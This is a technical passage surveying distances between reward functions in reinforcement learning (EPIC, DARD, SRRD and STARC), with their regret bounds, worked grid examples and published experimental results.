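In a continuous space there may be no finite K. An optimal policy may follow a single path, and a continuous D gives any single path zero weight. Changing the learned reward on that path could therefore cause any amount of regret without changing the EPIC distance.

Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most L for each unit of distance between two transitions. A reward that is right on average over a region then cannot be badly wrong at one point in it. In place of K they use a Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Their version is relaxed: D may supply up to α times its own weight at each point, for some chosen α of at least 1. The bound becomes

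regret ≤ 16‖R‖₂ [αd/(1 − γ) + L Σ γᵗB(t)]

where B(t) is the relaxed Wasserstein distance between D and the transitions at step t, for whichever of the two policies is further from D. The constant L has to refer to the standardised rewards. Gleave and colleagues state the theorem with the constant of the original rewards, but then halving both rewards would halve the regret and quarter the second term, which cannot be right in general.

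The second term does not shrink with d, so this bound alone allows some regret even at distance zero. A separate theorem shows that regret tends to zero as the distance does if D has a density above some positive minimum everywhere in a bounded space and no single transition has positive probability under either policy. The second condition excludes a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator that always starts in the same state.

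### How loose the bound is

For example, the rewards Path and Cliff on the three-by-three grid are 0.27 apart. Gleave and colleagues computed this distance with a D that contained only successful moves. On the slippery floor the agent also slides, so there is no finite K for that D. To cover every possible floor, let D be uniform over all combinations of state, action and next state, and suppose that the distance is still 0.27. Nine states and five actions give 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations. If moves always succeed and the agent always starts in the same cell, a deterministic policy makes one particular transition with certainty at each step, so K is 405.

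At γ = 0.99, the bound is 16 × 405 × 100 × 0.27 × ‖R‖₂, or about 175,000‖R‖₂. The returns of two policies can differ by at most 200 times the largest absolute reward, which would happen if one policy gained that reward at every step and the other lost it at every step. If all rewards in the grid are about the same size, ‖R‖₂ is about equal to the largest absolute reward, so the bound is roughly 875 times the largest possible difference and rules nothing out.

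More generally, the bound is below this ceiling only if 8Kd‖R‖₂ is less than the largest absolute reward. With K = 405 and rewards of equal magnitude, the distance must be below about 0.0003, a correlation of 0.9999998. Sampling error would usually hide such a small distance. On PointMass, even the most precise EPIC estimates had confidence intervals up to 0.006 wide. With perfect coverage, where K is 1, the distance must still be below 0.125.

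The bound is loose partly because the proof replaces the root-mean-square difference by the average absolute difference on D before multiplying by K. Applying K to the squared differences and then taking the root gives a bound with √K in place of K. For the grid, this reduces the factor from 405 to about 20 and the bound to about 8,700‖R‖₂, which is still far above the ceiling.

An evaluator can also lower K by removing transitions from D. In the ten-by-ten grid, where about 99% of the combinations are impossible, a D that is uniform over the possible ones reduces K about a hundredfold. However, the bound then doesn't cover environments in which a removed transition can occur. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, which requires someone to judge in advance which changes to T are plausible.

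In the earlier example, the learned reward swaps the values of states B and C (1 and 0) and is at a distance of 0.5 from the correct reward. Suppose that A is out of reach, the agent starts in B and γ = 0.9. An agent that optimizes the correct reward stays in B for a return of 10, while one that optimizes the learned reward goes to C for a return of 0, so the regret is 10. Because neither reward depends on the action, we can count just the nine pairs of current and next state, which gives K = 9. With ‖R‖₂ = 1.29, the bound is about 930, compared with the actual regret of 10.

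The theorem guarantees that, for a fixed ground truth and a D that covers every transition, regret under any dynamics approaches zero as the learned reward's EPIC distance from the ground truth approaches zero. At realistic distances, it does not give a usable estimate of lost return, so judging whether a distance of 0.05 or 0.3 is a concern requires experiments that measure returns after the dynamics change.

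### Large distances without regret

A large EPIC distance does not imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance between rewards can bound regret from below in every environment. Their example is an environment that sends the agent to a random state whatever action it takes. All policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero even if the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one and the EPIC distance is 1.

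The example works for rewards that depend only on states. If a reward also depends on actions, policies can differ in return even though they don't influence the next state. The conclusion still holds, because a lower bound for every environment would have to hold for every pair of rewards, and one state-only pair is enough to refute it.

This limit applies to any distance that ignores T. A distance computed for a particular T could be small whenever that T makes the difference between two rewards harmless. Skalse and colleagues built their STARC distances this way, and they judge EPIC by the standard those distances meet.

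### Soundness and completeness

The standard has two parts, both concerning one fixed environment. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one, with expected returns G₁ and G₂. For any two policies π₁ and π₂ with G₂(π₂) ≥ G₂(π₁), someone relying on the learned reward would be willing to replace π₁ with π₂. Skalse and colleagues compare the loss from this replacement, G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂), with the range of R₁, the gap between the highest and lowest returns that any policy can achieve under R₁ in this environment.

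A distance d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max G₁ − min G₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, at least one such pair of policies satisfies

G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max G₁ − min G₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires the distance to be zero if all policies have equal returns under R₁ and all have equal returns under R₂. A small distance is sufficient for a small worst-case loss if the distance is sound, and necessary if it is complete. Skalse and colleagues describe soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives. The constants may depend on the environment but not on the rewards, which matters a great deal for EPIC.

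Skalse and colleagues first strengthen the older result. Their Theorem 3 states that for some constant U, whatever the dynamics and the starting states,

G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≤ U × ‖R₁‖₂ × d(R₁, R₂)

for every pair of policies with G₂(π₂) ≥ G₂(π₁). (Here ‖R₁‖₂ is the root of the sum of squares over all transitions, which differs from a uniform average only by a fixed factor.) Theorem 4.9 covers only optimal policies, and training algorithms seldom find those. Theorem 3 also covers a developer who stops training early, or who replaces one mediocre policy by another because the learned reward gives it a higher score. The proof of Theorem 4.9 needs little change to show this, because the middle comparison in its chain uses only the fact that π̂ scores at least as high as π* under the learned reward.

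Theorem 4, however, states that EPIC is not sound in any environment. The only visible difference from Theorem 3 is that the range of R₁ replaces ‖R₁‖₂.

### Opposite rewards at a small distance

Skalse and colleagues prove Theorem 4 by taking two opposite rewards, shrinking both, and adding a large common part that makes no difference to behaviour in the given environment. The simplest case puts the common part on transitions that T rules out. Let r be an ordinary reward, let Q be a reward that is non-zero only on impossible transitions, and let

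R₁ = MQ + r and R₂ = MQ − r

for a large number M. The agent never makes a transition on which Q is non-zero, so its return under R₁ comes entirely from r and its return under R₂ entirely from −r. The best policy for one reward is the worst for the other, whatever the size of M. EPIC's canonicalisation, on the other hand, includes the impossible transitions. As M grows, MQ dominates both canonical rewards, their correlation approaches 1 and the distance approaches 0. The only requirement is that Q is not itself potential shaping, which canonicalisation would remove.

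For a worked example, put three states A, B and C in a row. The agent starts in B and can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state, so it cannot jump between A and C. Let r be 1 for entering A, 0 for entering B and −1 for entering C, and let Q be 1 for each of the two impossible jumps. Take γ = 0.9 and give all nine pairs of current and next state equal weight. The canonical versions of Q and r are then uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.82. The covariance of the canonical R₁ and R₂ is (0.46M)² − 0.82², and each has a variance of (0.46M)² + 0.82², so the distance works out at

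d = 0.82 / √((0.46M)² + 0.82²)

Under R₁ the best policy goes to A and stays there, for a return of 10. Under R₂ the best policy goes to C and stays there, for a return of −10 as measured by R₁. The regret is 20, the full range of returns under R₁.

| M | EPIC distance | Regret | Bound from Theorem 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 20 | 1,182 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 20 | 1,201 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 20 | 1,202 |
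| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 20 | 1,202 |

The last column shows how Theorems 3 and 4 can both be true. The bound does not fall with the distance, because ‖R₁‖₂ includes the impossible jumps and grows about as fast as the distance shrinks. The range of R₁ excludes those jumps and stays at 20. For one fixed R₁ in one fixed environment, the ratio of ‖R₁‖₂ to the range is fixed (provided the range is not zero), so a shrinking distance forces the relative loss towards zero. Soundness requires a single constant that works for all rewards, and no such constant exists because the ratio can be arbitrarily large for other rewards.

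Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be measured against the range of achievable returns. The size of a loss means little by itself because it depends on the scale of the reward, and a developer wants to know what share of the achievable return is at risk. This is persuasive when the deployment environment is known. When it is unknown, the range can't be computed, but ‖R₁‖₂ can, because it requires no knowledge of T. Having to use this weaker measure is one drawback of a distance that is meant to work for all dynamics.

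Suppose the dynamics in the example change so that a passage opens between A and C. With M = 1,000, the best policy under either reward is now to go back and forth through the passage forever, for a return of about 9,000. The best policies for the two rewards differ only in which end they visit first, and following R₂ lowers the return by about 1. A distance of 0.0018 describes this environment fairly but is badly misleading about the original. EPIC gives the same distance for both because it does not depend on T.

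A learned reward is very unlikely to match the ground truth so closely on jumps it has never seen while getting everything else backwards. But the two rewards can also share a large component on transitions that are possible. Suppose the true reward for a delivery robot includes a large bonus for sunny weather, and the learned reward reproduces it exactly. The robot cannot influence the weather, so the bonus adds the same amount to the return of every policy. If the weather component has a standard deviation of 100 across transitions, and the remaining parts of the two rewards are uncorrelated with it and exact opposites of each other with a standard deviation of 1, the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.01. The learned reward would still make the robot do the reverse of what its owner wants in every environment where it cannot control the weather. A developer can guard against this by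 checking how much of the variation in a reward comes from things the agent can affect.

### The same policy order at a large distance

EPIC is not complete either (Theorem 5). In a single environment, two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions rank all policies in the same order, yet they usually have a positive EPIC distance. Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger result that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even if they rank all policies in the same order in every environment. They conclude that EPIC cannot bound worst-case regret from below under almost any definition of regret.

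Their example has non-zero reward for only one action in one state. Taking action a₁ in state s₁ earns 1 under R₁ if the agent stays in s₁ and a small positive amount ε if it moves to s₂. R₂ swaps the two amounts. Under any T where a₁ can lead from s₁ to either of these states, its expected reward in s₁ is positive under both R₁ and R₂. The size of that expected reward only changes the scale of the returns, so under both rewards a policy is better the more often it takes a₁ in s₁, with early visits counting for more. If a₁ leads to neither state, both rewards are always zero and all policies are equally good.

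The distance in this example can be large. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and uniform distributions, it is 0.70, about the same as the distance between two uncorrelated rewards.

However, the example works only because no other action in s₁ carries a reward. Suppose that action a₂ earns 0.5 under both R₁ and R₂, and that both actions always leave the agent in s₁. Then R₁ favours a₁, which earns 1, while R₂ favours a₂, because a₁ earns only 0.1. If a₁ always led to s₂ instead, the preferences could change again. Ng and colleagues proved the converse, that only potential shaping is safe for every reward and all dynamics. The example does not contradict this, because the difference between R₁ and R₂ is harmless when added to the original R₁ but not when added to every reward.

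Theorem 5 thus resolves the formal question but is of little use to a developer working on ordinary tasks, in which many actions carry rewards. When two rewards lead to the same behaviour but have a large EPIC distance, a much more common reason is that they disagree on impossible transitions, for which a learned reward has no data.

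## Learned rewards evaluated on impossible transitions

A learned reward is typically a neural network, which returns a number for any input but is only informative near its training data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Nobody could have recorded such a move, so the network's value for it is likely to be arbitrary. EPIC relies on many such values because its canonicalisation pairs every state with next states drawn independently of it.

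A distance meant to apply under any dynamics has to include transitions that are impossible under the current ones, and a learned reward is least trustworthy on those transitions. Wulfe and colleagues accept that, without information about the dynamics, one could justifiably call two rewards different even if they differ only on impossible transitions. A large EPIC distance may then be a useful warning. If a door was locked throughout training and somebody later opens it, the agent will act on whatever values the network gives to moves through the doorway. But some transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a home, will remain impossible however the home changes, and errors on them can outweigh the rest of the comparison.

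### Sampling next states from a model

DARD keeps EPIC's Pearson distance but changes the canonicalisation. It needs a model of the dynamics T, which can be a simulator or another neural network fitted to data. The transformed reward is

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Here A is a random action, S' is a next state that T gives after s, and S'' is a next state that T gives after s'. If the model is right, the first two averages use only transitions that can occur. For example, the robot's reward for leaving the kitchen is compared with its rewards for other moves out of the kitchen.

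The last average, E[R(S', A, S'')], still includes transitions outside the training distribution, because S'' follows s' and not S'. In the earlier row of three states A, B and C, the agent can only stay put or move to a neighbour. For the move from B to C, S' can be A, since the agent could have gone left from B, and S'' can be C, since the agent can stay put at C. The formula then includes the reward for an impossible jump from A to C.

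Drawing the last state from the successors of S' would avoid such jumps, but shaping would no longer cancel. With a potential Φ, the average of γR(s', A, S'') includes γ²Φ(S''), which the last term has to remove, so both terms must use the same S''. Shaping then cancels whatever model supplies the next states. Wulfe and colleagues argue that the errors from these jumps are small because S' and S'' are both close to s and s'. At worst, the robot appears a step or two from where it should be.

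The row of three states shows how much this helps. Let the true reward again be 1 for entering A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Suppose the learned reward is correct on all seven possible moves but too high by the same amount on the two jumps between A and C. An agent trained on it behaves perfectly, so the ideal distance for this environment is zero. The table gives the distances for γ = 0.9, with equal weight on the seven possible moves. The actions left, stay and right are equally likely, and an agent that tries to move past either end of the row stays where it is.

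| Error on the two jumps | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

DARD is less sensitive to the error, but a large enough error pushes both distances towards 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards. Every state here is within two steps of every other, which is the least favourable case for DARD. In a large building, DARD would leave out nearly all the impossible moves that EPIC includes.

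To get more reliable values, an evaluator has to assume that the dynamics will stay much the same. Wulfe and colleagues state this assumption and consider it reasonable for many physical settings, but it is a serious restriction if the purpose of the comparison is to predict transfer. For example, the learned reward with an error of 2 is at a DARD distance of only 0.13. If a passage opens between A and C, this reward gives 1 for going from A to C and 3 for coming back, an average of 2 per step, while staying in A gives 1. An agent that starts in B therefore goes to A and then moves back and forth between A and C forever. Its return under the true reward is about 0.5, compared with 10 for staying in A.

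An evaluator who knows the new dynamics can use them in the formula and add the newly possible transitions to the coverage distribution. The network's values on those transitions would still be arbitrary, but they belong in the comparison because they would now affect the agent's behavior.

### Results in Bouncing Balls and Reacher

In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the agent accelerates in two dimensions to reach a goal while avoiding balls that move at random. In Reacher, it controls a robot arm that has to touch a target. For each environment they built five rewards to compare with the ground truth:

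- Shaping is the ground truth with added potential shaping.
- Feasibility equals Shaping on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones.
- Regress is a network fitted to the values of Shaping on recorded transitions.
- Regress OOD ("out-of-distribution") is the same kind of network, but its training data pair states with actions and next states drawn at random from the dataset, as EPIC does.
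- Pref is a network that learned from comparisons between stretches of behaviour, with the ground-truth return deciding which stretch was better.

They then trained a policy on each reward and scored the policy by the ground truth. They repeated everything, including data collection and reward learning, with five random seeds. They trained the networks on two million transitions in Bouncing Balls and four million in Reacher. As DARD's dynamics model, they used the simulator itself in Reacher and a simple model in which every ball keeps its velocity in Bouncing Balls.

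The table shows mean distances from the ground truth, multiplied by 1,000, on transitions from an agent that acts at random. "DARD-L" is DARD with a learned model of the dynamics. Shaping has a distance of zero under all three methods.

| Environment | Reward | DARD | DARD-L | EPIC | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regress OOD | 12 | 12 | 14 | 11.9 |
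| Bouncing Balls | Regress | 28 | 29 | 690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Pref | 110 | 108 | 697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regress OOD | 31 | 30 | 27 | 80.4 |
| Reacher | Regress | 50 | 47 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Pref | 64 | 63 | 165 | 32.8 |

Regress in Bouncing Balls is the clearest case. A policy trained on it does as well as one trained on Shaping, and its DARD distance is 0.028, but its EPIC distance is 0.690, close to that of an unrelated reward. The Regress OOD network differs only in that it was trained on EPIC's own mixture of possible and impossible transitions, and its EPIC distance is 0.014. This indicates that the large EPIC distance for Regress comes from the impossible transitions rather than a poor fit to the task.

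Regress OOD is a control, not a practical remedy. Wulfe and colleagues could label impossible transitions because a program computed the ground-truth reward. A person would struggle to rate a transition in which a robot is in the kitchen at one moment and in the attic at the next.

The size of EPIC's error in Bouncing Balls is also partly due to the experiment's design. Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the networks input features that are prone to this problem, such as the squared distance other balls move in one step, which is tiny for real motion but huge when EPIC pairs two unrelated states. In Reacher, where the networks received the plain state, action and next state, EPIC's distance for Regress was 0.182.

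Reacher is the better test of ranking because the two rewards that someone could learn in practice lead to very different returns. The policy trained on Regress scored 82, as well as one trained on the ground truth, while the policy trained on Pref scored 33. But EPIC put Pref slightly closer to the ground truth, at 165 against 182. This reversal is uncertain because there were only five seeds and the standard errors were about 4 and 11, which makes the gap of 17 about one and a half times its own standard error. On transitions from an expert policy, the two distances were nearly equal, at 170 and 175. It is safer to conclude that EPIC failed to separate a good reward from a bad one. DARD did separate them, with a gap of 14 and a standard error of about 3, and it kept the same order on the expert's transitions.

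DARD's values are harder to interpret than its rankings. In Reacher, return falls by about 60% when the distance increases from 0.050 to 0.064. In Bouncing Balls, Pref has a distance of 0.110, yet its policy's return is only about a tenth lower than Shaping's. The values also depend on the coverage distribution. On the expert's transitions in Reacher, Regress has a distance of 0.184, almost three times Pref's distance under random actions. An evaluator could not use these figures to choose one threshold for an acceptable reward, but could still compare several rewards on the same transitions.

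To cover a wider range of rewards, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 reward functions for Reacher with random weights on the distance to the target, the size of the action and the bonus for reaching the target. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns. The sign of the bonus explained much of the pattern, since a negative bonus makes the agent avoid the target. The exceptions included some rewards with small distances but low returns. These rewards gave nearly all their reward at the target, and the agents needed longer training to find it, so the low returns were due to insufficient training rather than a flaw in DARD. All 128 rewards were formulas with reliable values everywhere, so this experiment does not test DARD's main advantage.

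All of these policies worked in the environment that supplied the training data. The results therefore support DARD as a predictor of return when the dynamics do not change, but they do not test its predictions for new dynamics.

### Errors in the model of the dynamics

Outside a simulator, a developer will usually have to learn the transition model T. DARD-L gave almost the same distances as DARD under random actions, partly because it predicts only one step ahead, so errors cannot accumulate.

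On the expert's transitions in Reacher, however, the learned model lowered the distance for Regress from 184 to 143 and the distance for Pref from 251 to 210. Wulfe and colleagues traced this to the expert holding the arm close to the target. The bonus there depends on whether the arm is within a threshold distance, and the learned rewards are least accurate near that threshold. On average, the learned model predicted that the arm would end up farther from the target than it did. More of its predicted states were therefore clearly outside the threshold, where the rewards agree, so the comparison missed some of the disagreement.

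The same mistake could hide a dangerous difference between rewards. Wulfe and colleagues describe a traffic model that never predicts collisions because they are rare in its data. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions might then appear equivalent. DARD will still detect the difference if the coverage distribution contains collisions, because the first term in the formula is the reward for the observed transition.

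Errors in the model cannot make two rewards look different if they differ only by shaping, because shaping cancels for any T. But two rewards that agree on every possible transition can look different if a faulty model generates impossible transitions on which they disagree.

### Point Maze and nearly equal rewards

DARD performed poorly in Point Maze, a simulated navigation task from the experiments by Gleave and colleagues. Wulfe and colleagues fitted a network directly to the ground-truth reward there. The EPIC distance between the two was 0.015 on random transitions and 0.034 on the expert's, while the DARD distances were 0.195 and 0.480. (The low EPIC distances were not a perfect prediction either, since the policy trained on the network scored −8.0 against −4.7 for the ground truth.)

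This happens because DARD compares each transition with its neighbours. In Point Maze the agent moves only a short distance per time step and the reward changes smoothly, so all the available moves receive almost the same reward. DARD subtracts the reward they share, and much of what remains is the network's error.

For example, suppose that after this subtraction the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the network adds independent errors of the same size. The correlation between true and learned values is then 0.71, which gives a distance of 0.38. If each step is five times as long and the true differences grow in proportion, the correlation rises to 0.98 and the distance falls to 0.10. When Wulfe and colleagues multiplied the time step in Point Maze by five, DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. They had also lengthened the time step in Reacher before their main experiment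 there, for the same reason, but an evaluator cannot always choose the time step freely.

Point Maze was an easier test for EPIC than Bouncing Balls or Reacher. The true reward in Point Maze does not depend on the next state, so the network learned to largely ignore the next state, and pairing a state with an impossible next state did little harm.

### Objections to DARD as a measure of regret

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD has no regret bound, and conclude that it does not provide the guarantees they want from a distance. One reason is that DARD removes potential shaping but not S'-redistribution, so it can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards even if every policy has the same expected return under both. This gap is surprising because DARD already requires T, which is all an evaluator needs to average the reward over next states.

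The transitions from S' to S'' also allow DARD to change the optimal policies, because its last term depends on s and s' jointly and so is not potential shaping. For example, if we subtract 10 from the true reward for each impossible jump in the row of three states, the best policy is still to go to A and stay there. But DARD's transformed reward is 0.33 for staying in A, 3 for moving from B to A and 1.33 for moving from A to B, so the best policy becomes moving back and forth between A and B forever. EPIC's canonical reward always has the same optimal policies as the original, and the proof of its regret bound depends on this.

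The opposite rewards that show EPIC is unsound also show that DARD is unsound. They are the true reward on the row of three states and its opposite, with the same large number M added to both on the two impossible jumps. On the seven possible moves, the DARD distance between them is 0.59 for M = 10, 0.074 for M = 100 and 0.0074 for M = 1,000. For every M, following the wrong reward gives the lowest achievable return instead of the highest. So the kind of regret bound that Skalse and colleagues require cannot hold for DARD in this environment.

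They also compared the distances experimentally in small random environments, where the correlation with regret was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. DARD had almost no advantage, which is not surprising because the rewards were randomly generated functions, not networks with unreliable values outside their training data. In addition, Wulfe and colleagues took the next states in the coverage distribution from an agent's behaviour, but in this comparison they were drawn independently, so even the final correlation in the DARD calculation includes impossible transitions.

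### Rewards that are missing

DARD was designed to handle rewards that return bad values on impossible transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider a related case in which the evaluator has only a log of transitions with their rewards, so transitions outside the log have no value. They call this shortage "transition sparsity" and attribute it either to recording too few runs or to an environment that allows few transitions. In the ten-by-ten grid, for example, an agent that moves one cell at a time produces fewer than 400 of the 40,000 combinations, however long it runs.

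Missing rewards stop EPIC from fully removing shaping. EPIC uses the average reward for leaving s to add back Φ(s) and cancel the shaping term −Φ(s). The usual estimator divides by the total number of rewards, including the missing ones, so if the log contains a fraction v of them, the estimator adds back only vΦ(s). This leaves −(1 − v)Φ(s), with a similar remainder for s' and a smaller one for the states that follow. With four actions and 100 possible next states, the log contains at most 4 of the 400 rewards for leaving a cell, so v is at most 1% and nearly all the shaping remains.

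The obvious fix is to divide by the number of rewards actually found. Nyanhongo and colleagues also tested this version, which was generally more accurate when data were sparse. It removes Φ(s) and Φ(s') completely, but leaves the average potential of the states that follow s and of those that follow s'. These averages vary across transitions, so they still affect the correlation.

### SRRD's additional terms

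SRRD adds terms to cancel these averages as well. It sorts the states in the log into six groups:

| Group | States |
|---|---|
| S₁ | those that follow s' |
| S₂ | those that follow s, except terminal states |
| S₃ | all states in which a logged transition starts |
| S₄ | those that follow S₃ |
| S₅ | those that follow S₁ |
| S₆ | those that follow S₂ |

The canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

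The first three averages correspond to EPIC's, restricted to successors that occur in the data. With shaping, they leave γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄), where each Φ is an average over the group. The fourth average adds γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₁), which replaces the potential of S₁ with that of S₅. The last average adds γ²Φ(S₄) − γ³Φ(S₅), which removes the potentials of S₄ and S₅. The remaining two averages do the same for S₂, S₆ and S₃, so no potentials remain if all the required rewards are available.

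Some of the necessary transitions are usually missing from the log. S₅ follows S₁, so the log should contain many transitions from S₁ to S₅, but it need not contain those from the much larger group S₄ to S₅, or those from S₃ to S₆. Nyanhongo and colleagues chose the groups so that S₁ lies within S₄ and S₂ within S₃, which ensures that at least some of the necessary transitions are present. They also show how to add further terms to the series, with each round multiplying the possible remainder by another factor of γ. They stop here because the computation grows quickly. For N_V transitions under comparison and N_M samples for the averages, the computation is roughly proportional to N_V × N_M for EPIC and to N_V × N_M² for DARD and SRRD.

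### Theoretical claims for SRRD

Nyanhongo and colleagues support SRRD with a theorem about the relative shaping error, which is the residual shaping that varies between transitions, divided by an upper bound on the size of the canonical reward. Let M now be the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward. If the log contains almost all transitions that follow its own dynamics, the error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD.

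This ordering is weaker evidence than it appears. In the proof, the residual shaping has the same limit of 2M for all three methods. The results differ only because this limit is divided by Z times the number of terms that remain in the formula when the other transitions are missing (two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD), so a formula gets a better result just by having more terms. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the actual order of performance may differ from the order in the theorem.

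There is a better reason to expect an improvement. If EPIC lacks the rewards it needs, it can fail to cancel the potentials of s and s'. In the same situation, SRRD leaves the average potentials of S₅ and S₆, which are groups of states two steps further on. An average over many states tends to vary less across transitions than the potential of a single state, and only that variation affects a correlation.

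They also prove a regret bound:

G_R(π*) − G_R(π̂) ≤ 32K‖R‖₂ d / (1 − γ)

Here d is the SRRD distance, and the other symbols mean the same as in EPIC's bound. The factor is 32 instead of 16 because the canonical reward has eight terms instead of four. The bound is possible because none of SRRD's terms depends jointly on s and s', as DARD's last term does. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution and no states are terminal, the canonical reward is the original reward plus potential shaping and a constant.

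The proof also requires the canonical reward to have a mean of zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues show this only when the distribution of next states is the same from every state, which is close to full coverage. They prove elsewhere that EPIC, DARD and SRRD coincide under full coverage, so this step does not cover the sparse data that SRRD is intended for. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as the Pearson distance already does, avoids the problem here as it does for EPIC. The resulting bound replaces ‖R‖₂ with the canonical reward's standard deviation and the factor of 32 with 4.

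K is still the obstacle under new dynamics. Potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal under any T, so the corrected bound would also hold after a change, but only if the coverage distribution contains every transition that the two policies make in the new environment. If a door was locked in the old environment, the log has no transitions through it, and K is infinite if either policy now goes through that door.

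### Tests of SRRD

In 2025, Nyanhongo and colleagues first tested whether the distances can identify equivalent rewards from sparse data. They used a 20-by-20 grid and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls on a grid of the same size. In each of 200 simulations, they generated a reward and a shaped copy, with shaping terms up to five times as large as the rewards. The two are equivalent, so the correct distance between them is always zero. To sample each reward, they ran a random policy between 1 and 2,000 times.

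When the agent had a 10% chance of jumping to a random state, so that enough runs could reach most transitions, SRRD approached zero with the least data. DARD was generally second and EPIC third, and both improved as coverage increased. Without random jumps, coverage stayed below 10% however many runs there were. EPIC then performed almost as badly as a Pearson distance without canonicalisation, as expected if it removes only a few per cent of the shaping, while SRRD did much better than the other methods.

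A further test added random noise to the shaped reward. SRRD still outperformed the other distances when the noise was no larger than the largest shaped reward. With noise up to five times that size, all the distances performed about as badly as the plain Pearson distance. This may not be a defect, since that much noise changes the task itself.

A distance must tell different rewards apart as well as recognise equivalent ones, because a distance that always returned zero would pass the equivalence test perfectly. The second experiment tested both abilities. Nyanhongo and colleagues created agents with different policies, recorded several sets of trajectories from each, and obtained one reward function from each set. A classifier then predicted which agent a new reward function came from by taking the most common label among the most similar labelled reward functions.

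They did this in seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. The rewards were either specified by hand, such as a game score, or learned by one of three inverse reinforcement learning algorithms: Maximum Entropy, an adversarial method, or one based on preferences between trajectories. The table averages the published accuracies over the seven domains.

| Source of the rewards | Plain Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
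|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-specified | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Inferred from behaviour | 68.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and source. In significance tests by Nyanhongo and colleagues, it beat EPIC in 22 combinations and DARD in 24. Its lead was about three percentage points for rewards inferred from behaviour and larger for hand-specified rewards, some of which had random shaping added. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that the inferred rewards also contained differences that were not due to potential shaping and that SRRD does not remove.

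The classification results do not directly measure lost return. Two agents can behave differently enough for a classifier to separate them and still earn the same return, and two rewards inferred from one agent can differ in a rare but very important situation. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not score policies trained on the inferred rewards, either in the original domains or under changed dynamics.

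## STARC distances, computed for one environment

EPIC, DARD and SRRD remove potential shaping from a reward but not S'-redistribution, even though redistribution does not change any policy's return when the dynamics T are fixed. The STARC distances, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, remove both. Each distance in the STARC family is defined for a single environment with its own T, starting states and discount.

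### Building the distance

A STARC distance begins with a canonicalisation function c, which must be linear and may change a reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution. It must give two rewards the same canonical version exactly when these changes turn one into the other. The evaluator then divides each canonical reward by its norm, commonly the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), to remove the effect of positive scaling. Finally, the evaluator measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, usually as the norm of their difference.

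With the L2 norm in both steps, the distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for exact opposites, and uncorrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart. If the canonical rewards have a mean of zero, half of this distance is the Pearson distance. Normalization leaves a canonical reward unchanged if it is zero everywhere, so the STARC distance from a reward that consists only of shaping to any other reward is defined, while the EPIC distance is not.

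For their experiments, Skalse and colleagues used a canonicalisation called Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). The evaluator picks any policy π and computes its value function V^π(s), the expected return of following π from state s. The canonical reward is

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')]

where S' is a next state that T gives after s and a. The result no longer depends on s', because the formula averages over next states. S'-redistribution leaves this average and V^π unchanged, so it has no effect on the canonical reward.

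Shaping cancels for a different reason. Along any trajectory from s, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s), so shaping turns V^π(s) into V^π(s) − Φ(s). Inserting the shaped reward and its value function into the formula gives

R + γΦ(S') − Φ(s) − [V^π(s) − Φ(s)] + γ[V^π(S') − Φ(S')] = R − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')

The expected value of R(s, a, S') + γV^π(S') is the return from taking action a once and following π afterwards. VAL subtracts the return from following π throughout. The difference is the advantage function of π, which measures how much an agent gains or loses by departing from π for one step. Two rewards are therefore at distance zero if their advantage functions for π are equal up to a positive scale factor.

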